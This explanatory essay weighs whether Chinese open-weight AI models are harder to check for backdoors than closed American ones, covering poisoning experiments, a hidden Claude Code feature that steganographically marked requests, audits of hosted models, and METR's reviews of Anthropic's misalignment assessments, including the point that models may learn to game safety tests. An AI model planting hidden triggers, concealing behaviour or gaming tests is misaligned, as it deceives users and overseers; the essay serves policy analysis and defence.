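The department used a law that grew out of its 2017 directive against Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company (Mayer Brown, 2025). Officials did not publish proof of a backdoor in that case either. A company that has already lost a government's business cannot lose it again if someone later finds a trigger, so L is smaller.

The DHS order to remove DeepSeek from federal systems also reduces what a laboratory could gain from a backdoor, because a trigger in a DeepSeek model cannot harm an agency that no longer runs it. That protection probably matters more to the agencies than any loss of deterrence. But the order does not cover private computers, according to *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026). Private companies may still run the models, and a laboratory caught planting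 a backdoor could still lose their business.

Remler argued in Just Security that a ban without published evidence looks arbitrary to businesses and allied governments. Such a ban also gives a laboratory less reason to stay honest, since it can lose its customers whether or not it plants a backdoor. Restrictions tied to published test results would preserve more of the deterrent.

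## Are closed American models any easier to verify?

Closed American models are harder for a customer to check than Chinese open-weight ones. The customer cannot scan the weights, keep a fixed copy or run the model offline, and the training data is just as secret. A business that rejects a Chinese model only because nobody can verify it has the same reason to reject a closed American one. This does not make either model safer, and a buyer may still have good reason to think one developer is more likely than another to plant a backdoor.

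### What a customer can inspect

If a hospital in Chicago decides that Qwen is too risky and pays for Claude or GPT instead, it still doesn't know what went into the model's training. Without the weights, it also cannot use Microsoft's scanner or any similar method. A saboteur working for the vendor would not need a hidden trigger, because the vendor can directly alter the answers any one customer receives.

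Willison regards secret training data as the root of the problem, and OpenAI keeps its data secret just as Alibaba does. A few developers do publish their training data. The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, releases the data and code for its OLMo models along with the weights, so an investigator who suspects that a certain phrase is a trigger can search the data for it. Nathan Lambert, whose team builds OLMo, has promoted it as an alternative to the Chinese models, while admitting that he is biased.

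The table compares the three kinds of model for an American customer that runs the open models on its own machines.

| | Chinese open-weight model | Closed American model | Fully documented open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the customer scan the weights? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can the customer search the training data? | No | No | Yes |
| Can the customer run it offline? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can the developer change it after purchase? | No | Yes | No |
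| Whom could the customer sue? | A company in China, whose licence usually disclaims liability | An American company, whose contract usually caps damages | The developer, whose licence usually disclaims liability |

Fully documented models are the easiest to inspect, but they have usually been less capable than the leading Chinese and American ones. Their training data is also too vast for anyone to read, as Zingg and colleagues pointed out. Publishing the data helps investigators much more when they already have a suspicion.

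Closed models can also change while a customer is using them. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave GPT-4 the same questions about prime numbers in March and June 2023, and its accuracy fell from 84 to 51 percent. Vendors now offer dated versions that they promise not to change. But a customer cannot check that promise by comparing file hashes, and vendors eventually retire old versions.

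Open weights make this kind of check possible even when another company hosts the model. *Model Equality Testing*, a 2024 paper by Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin, compared 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with the weights Meta had published. It found that 11 of the services gave answers that differed statistically from those of the published weights, a comparison that would have been impossible if Meta had not released them.

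Without the weights, an auditor can still compare a closed model's answers with those of its competitors. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* did this with Meta AI Chat, using 50 questions on subjects that might embarrass Meta. The chatbot's answers stood out from those of the other models, while answers from the open version of Llama 4 did not. An American company's hosted model can therefore behave differently from the weights it publishes. However, because the auditors had to choose the subject in advance, this method can confirm a suspicion but will rarely find a trigger that nobody has thought of.

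An insider can also change a hosted model quickly. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt. Users noticed within hours because the behaviour was obvious. Outsiders would probably have missed an instruction that applied to only one customer.

A closed American vendor does look better on liability. Its customers have a contract with a company whose assets an American court can reach. Standard terms often cap damages at roughly what the customer paid over the previous year, which could be far less than the cost of a stolen database. California law does not let a company use such a cap to escape responsibility for deliberate harm, so the cap might not protect a vendor that had planted a backdoor. But the customer would have to prove that the vendor did it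 on purpose, and the vendor would hold nearly all the evidence.

### Two hundred and fifty poisoned documents

Any developer, American or Chinese, could also unknowingly ship a backdoor. In October 2025 Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published an experiment that measured how many poisoned documents an outsider would need to plant such a backdoor.

The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a fixed marker and random tokens. The documents were meant to make the model output gibberish whenever the marker appeared. A hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 were enough for every model size.

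Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain share of the training data, which would make large models much harder to poison. The largest model in this experiment had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet needed no more poison. Its 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion, a share of

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

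Writing 250 documents is easy, and getting a developer to collect them may not be very hard either. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have been enough to poison 0.01 percent of either of two large collections of images. The collections listed web addresses, and an attacker could buy the ones that had expired and put new material there.

The 250-document result has important limits. Writing gibberish is much simpler than inserting a well-disguised flaw into a program, and users would notice gibberish at once. Kimi K3 has more than 200 times as many weights as the largest model tested, and the researchers said they did not know whether the pattern would continue in larger models. Their main experiments also left out the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, which might weaken the backdoor.

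In a smaller set of tests, the team poisoned the fine-tuning data of two already trained models, including OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. A year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* came closer to a realistic attack by planting a computer command, but it too used only small models.

These experiments support the parity argument because American and Chinese laboratories both collect much of their data from the public internet. A Chinese intelligence agency could try to poison an American model this way without any laboratory's help. But the experiments provide no evidence about deliberate sabotage by the developer, which is what critics of Chinese models mainly fear.

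### China's warning about Claude Code

In July 2026 the Chinese government's National Vulnerability Database, a security platform linked to the industry ministry, warned of a backdoor in Claude Code, the coding agent made by the American company Anthropic. CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* describes the allegation that the program could send users' locations and "identity-related identifiers" to Anthropic without their consent. The warning covered versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196, and the database told users to uninstall them or upgrade.

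The hidden code was real. About a week before the warning, a developer known as Thereallo had taken version 2.1.196 apart and published the relevant parts. Thereallo (2026) explains in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* that the code became active only when someone had redirected the program through another address, such as a company's own gateway or an unofficial reseller, instead of connecting to Anthropic directly.

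The program then checked whether the computer's time zone was Shanghai or Urumqi, whether the address was on a stored list, and whether the address contained the name of a Chinese AI laboratory, such as DeepSeek or Moonshot. According to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 回应 Claude Code 暗藏代码检测中国用户*, the list had 147 entries, many of them Chinese companies and resellers of access to Claude.

Claude Code hid the results in the line that gives the model today's date, which it sent with every request. If the computer was in a Chinese time zone, the date had slashes instead of hyphens. The other two checks determined which of four nearly identical characters appeared as the apostrophe in "Today's." Anthropic had disguised the list inside the program and never mentioned the feature in its release notes.

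The feature resembled a backdoor because it was deliberate, concealed and active only under certain conditions. But it was in an ordinary program, not in Claude's weights, and nothing in the published code stole files or let anyone take over a computer. Thereallo thought it was not malicious, but a strange choice for a tool that requires so much trust. The hidden information was three yes-or-no answers, and the Chinese warning made it sound worse than that, though the same block of text could also include the user's email address in plain view.

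Anthropic admitted the feature existed. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, wrote that it was an experiment from March, meant to catch unauthorised resellers and large-scale distillation. Shihipar added that the team had since found better defences and had already planned to remove it. According to *偷藏3个月，Anthropic删除识别“中国AI”的隐藏代码，官方回应* (屠, 2026), the company neither disputed the technical findings nor explained why it had kept the feature secret.

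Anthropic was due to remove the code on 1 or 2 July (accounts differ), before the official Chinese warning on 8 July. *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code 'backdoor' risks* (Chow, 2026) reports the company's response that people in China had never had permission to use Claude Code. That may be true, but it does not justify hiding the code from everyone else who installed the tool.

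The timing suggests that politics played a part on both sides. In June, Anthropic had accused Alibaba of copying its models, and Alibaba told its staff to stop using Claude Code from 10 July. The Next Web's *China and the US are now warning against each other’s AI* reports that in the same week, two committees of the US House of Representatives were investigating American companies that build on Chinese models.

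This is good evidence for the parity argument. An American developer shipped a concealed feature aimed partly at Chinese users, and it went unreported for almost three months. Thereallo could find it because Claude Code runs on the user's own computer, where anyone with enough skill can reverse-engineer the program. If Anthropic had instead trained Claude to respond differently to signs of a Chinese user, no outsider could have searched the weights for the rule.

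### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

The US government has treated an American vendor's control over its model as a security risk. The Next Web reported in October 2026, in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, that Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

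On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the designation. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

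This reasoning could apply to almost any closed model. A vendor that can update, restrict or withdraw a model has power over everyone who depends on it, whatever country the vendor is in. Moonshot has no such power over a copy of Kimi that someone has already downloaded. The court's reasoning therefore favors an open-weight Chinese model over a closed American one on this one point.

The argument was about who decides how the military may use Claude, so the case is not evidence that Anthropic hid anything in the model. The designation may not have been a purely technical judgement. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The ruling also shows that an American laboratory can take its own government to court and sometimes win.

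### What METR could check at Anthropic

Some American laboratories give outside evaluators information that customers never see. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study by METR, an American nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, examined the risks from AI agents that developers use internally.

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, is the company's own assessment of the danger from misalignment, which means a model acting on aims that its developer did not intend. The report rates the expected harm as low for unknown cases of misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, the category closest to a hidden trigger. It also claims that the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" is low, and the public version covers that claim on a single page. The report lists as a limitation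 that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find, and more harmful, than Anthropic expects.

In October, three METR researchers reviewed the assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed that the risk was probably low, but credited this mainly to the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

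Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version persuaded the reviewers that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. The review made this finding public, and no customer could have discovered it. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it did neither.

But the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". They could judge whether the company's argument made sense, but they could not have found a trigger in Claude by reading the report.

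METR has since gained much better access. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff could use its internal systems almost as freely as its own risk team. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the company also gave them work computers and office space and has no veto over the publication of their risk analysis.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November and drew on much unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic could still remove confidential details, but METR could tell readers about the removals and whether the conclusions depended on those details.

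None of this is a search for planted triggers, and evaluators have no agreed way to certify a model even with full access. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make standardised safety claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. A model may also do well on published safety tests because it learned to game them during training.

Outsiders can examine Alibaba's weights without asking permission, but they know little about what happens inside the company. METR can learn a good deal about Anthropic, but the public cannot examine its models' weights. Access to the weights is probably more useful for finding a planted trigger, while access to a company's staff and records would help more in finding out whether somebody ordered one.

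### Motive and jurisdiction

Critics of Chinese models can accept all this and still treat the two countries' models differently. The chance of a backdoor depends on whether somebody wanted to plant one and could make the developer cooperate, as well as on how easily outsiders could find it. An American power company has an obvious reason to fear Chinese intelligence, but an American laboratory would gain very little by sabotaging the company.

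The two governments also have different powers over their companies. A Chinese laboratory that received a secret order under the National Intelligence Law would have little hope of refusing. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order telling Apple to write software that would help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple refused, published its reasons and fought the order in court until the FBI found another way into the phone.

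American courts can also make closed developers reveal some of what they keep secret. During The New York Times' copyright lawsuit, OpenAI had to let the newspaper's lawyers search its training data on computers OpenAI controlled. A customer who sued over a suspected backdoor could ask for similar access. In 2025, California also passed a law protecting employees of large AI developers who report serious dangers, which makes it riskier for a developer to involve many people in a secret.

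Remler adds in Just Security that American developers test their models rigorously and publish extensive documentation, while Chinese developers do neither. That is too harsh, since all four Chinese developers that Meinhardt and colleagues profiled had published technical reports. American laboratories do publish more about safety, but those publications are better evidence that a company is open than that its models have no trigger.

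Remler's best precedent is a ban that did not require proof of a backdoor. In June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned Kaspersky's antivirus software because Russian law could compel the company to help the intelligence services, and because the software had privileged access to users' computers. The decision did not depend on how well the software performed. The same reasoning would allow the department to ban Moonshot's models because of who controls Moonshot.

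The Kaspersky precedent fits some uses of Chinese models better than others. Antivirus software stays in contact with its maker and receives constant updates, so Kaspersky could have changed it at any time. DeepSeek has similar control over its API, but Qwen's developer lacks that control over a copy on a company's own server. The comparison is closer if that copy works as an agent with access to passwords.

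American companies are open to suspicion too. Claude Code shows that a laboratory may hide a feature for commercial reasons, and the NSA reportedly paid RSA to make a weak encryption method its default. American courts make such behaviour more likely to be exposed eventually, but they did not prevent it.

### Buyers in other countries

A German manufacturer or an Indian ministry has to consider the American government as well as the Chinese one. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American courts and law enforcement agencies can require American service providers to hand over data they control, even if they store it abroad. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners overseas through American companies, without an individual warrant for each target. In 2024, Congress widened the range of companies subject to Section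 702.

These powers worry some of America's allies. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the American authorities without French approval.

Both laws are mainly about data, and neither clearly allows the government to order a laboratory to plant a trigger in a model. But a foreign company concerned only with protecting its data may be safer running Qwen on its own machines, with limited network access, than sending its documents to OpenAI.

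The fear of a planted trigger is harder to compare between American and Chinese models. The CIA's secret ownership of Crypto AG is a better-documented backdoor case than any involving a Chinese AI model. A Polish ministry might still trust Washington more than Beijing because the United States is Poland's ally. A Brazilian ministry might see little difference, or might care more about the risk of losing access to a closed model. Anthropic already blocks users in China and other countries it considers adversarial, whereas nobody can take back weights that a ministry has downloaded.

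### What follows from parity

The parity argument works well against banning Chinese models solely because nobody can prove that they are free of backdoors. The same is true of closed American models, so a government that reasons this way should ban those too. To treat them differently, it needs another reason, such as motive or jurisdiction, but it then has to defend its estimate of how likely Beijing is to use its power over developers to plant backdoors.

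Suppose, for illustration, that an American power company thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a Chinese model contains a backdoor and a 1 percent chance that an American one does. Testers examine both models and find nothing, using tests that had a 5 percent chance of finding a backdoor in either model if one existed. By the formula given earlier, the two probabilities fall to about 9.5 percent and 0.95 percent. Although the models were equally hard to verify, the company's estimate of the chance of a backdoor is still about ten times as high for the Chinese model.

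A buyer who started at 5 percent for both models would end at about 4.8 percent for both, and would have no reason to single out the Chinese one. The two buyers disagree about the developers and their governments, and comparing how well outsiders can inspect the models will not settle that disagreement.

Learning that a closed American model is hard to verify also does not lower the probability that Qwen contains a trigger. A company that had trusted its American supplier without much thought might reasonably worry more about the American model and no less about the Chinese one. It could then limit what either model may do.

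Remler's proposed standards would apply to every model, open or closed, American or foreign, so they would meet the demand for equal treatment. But if those standards included a serious search for backdoors, testers would need the models' weights. They could download Kimi K3's weights, but OpenAI and Anthropic would have to agree to hand over theirs or let the testers work in their offices.
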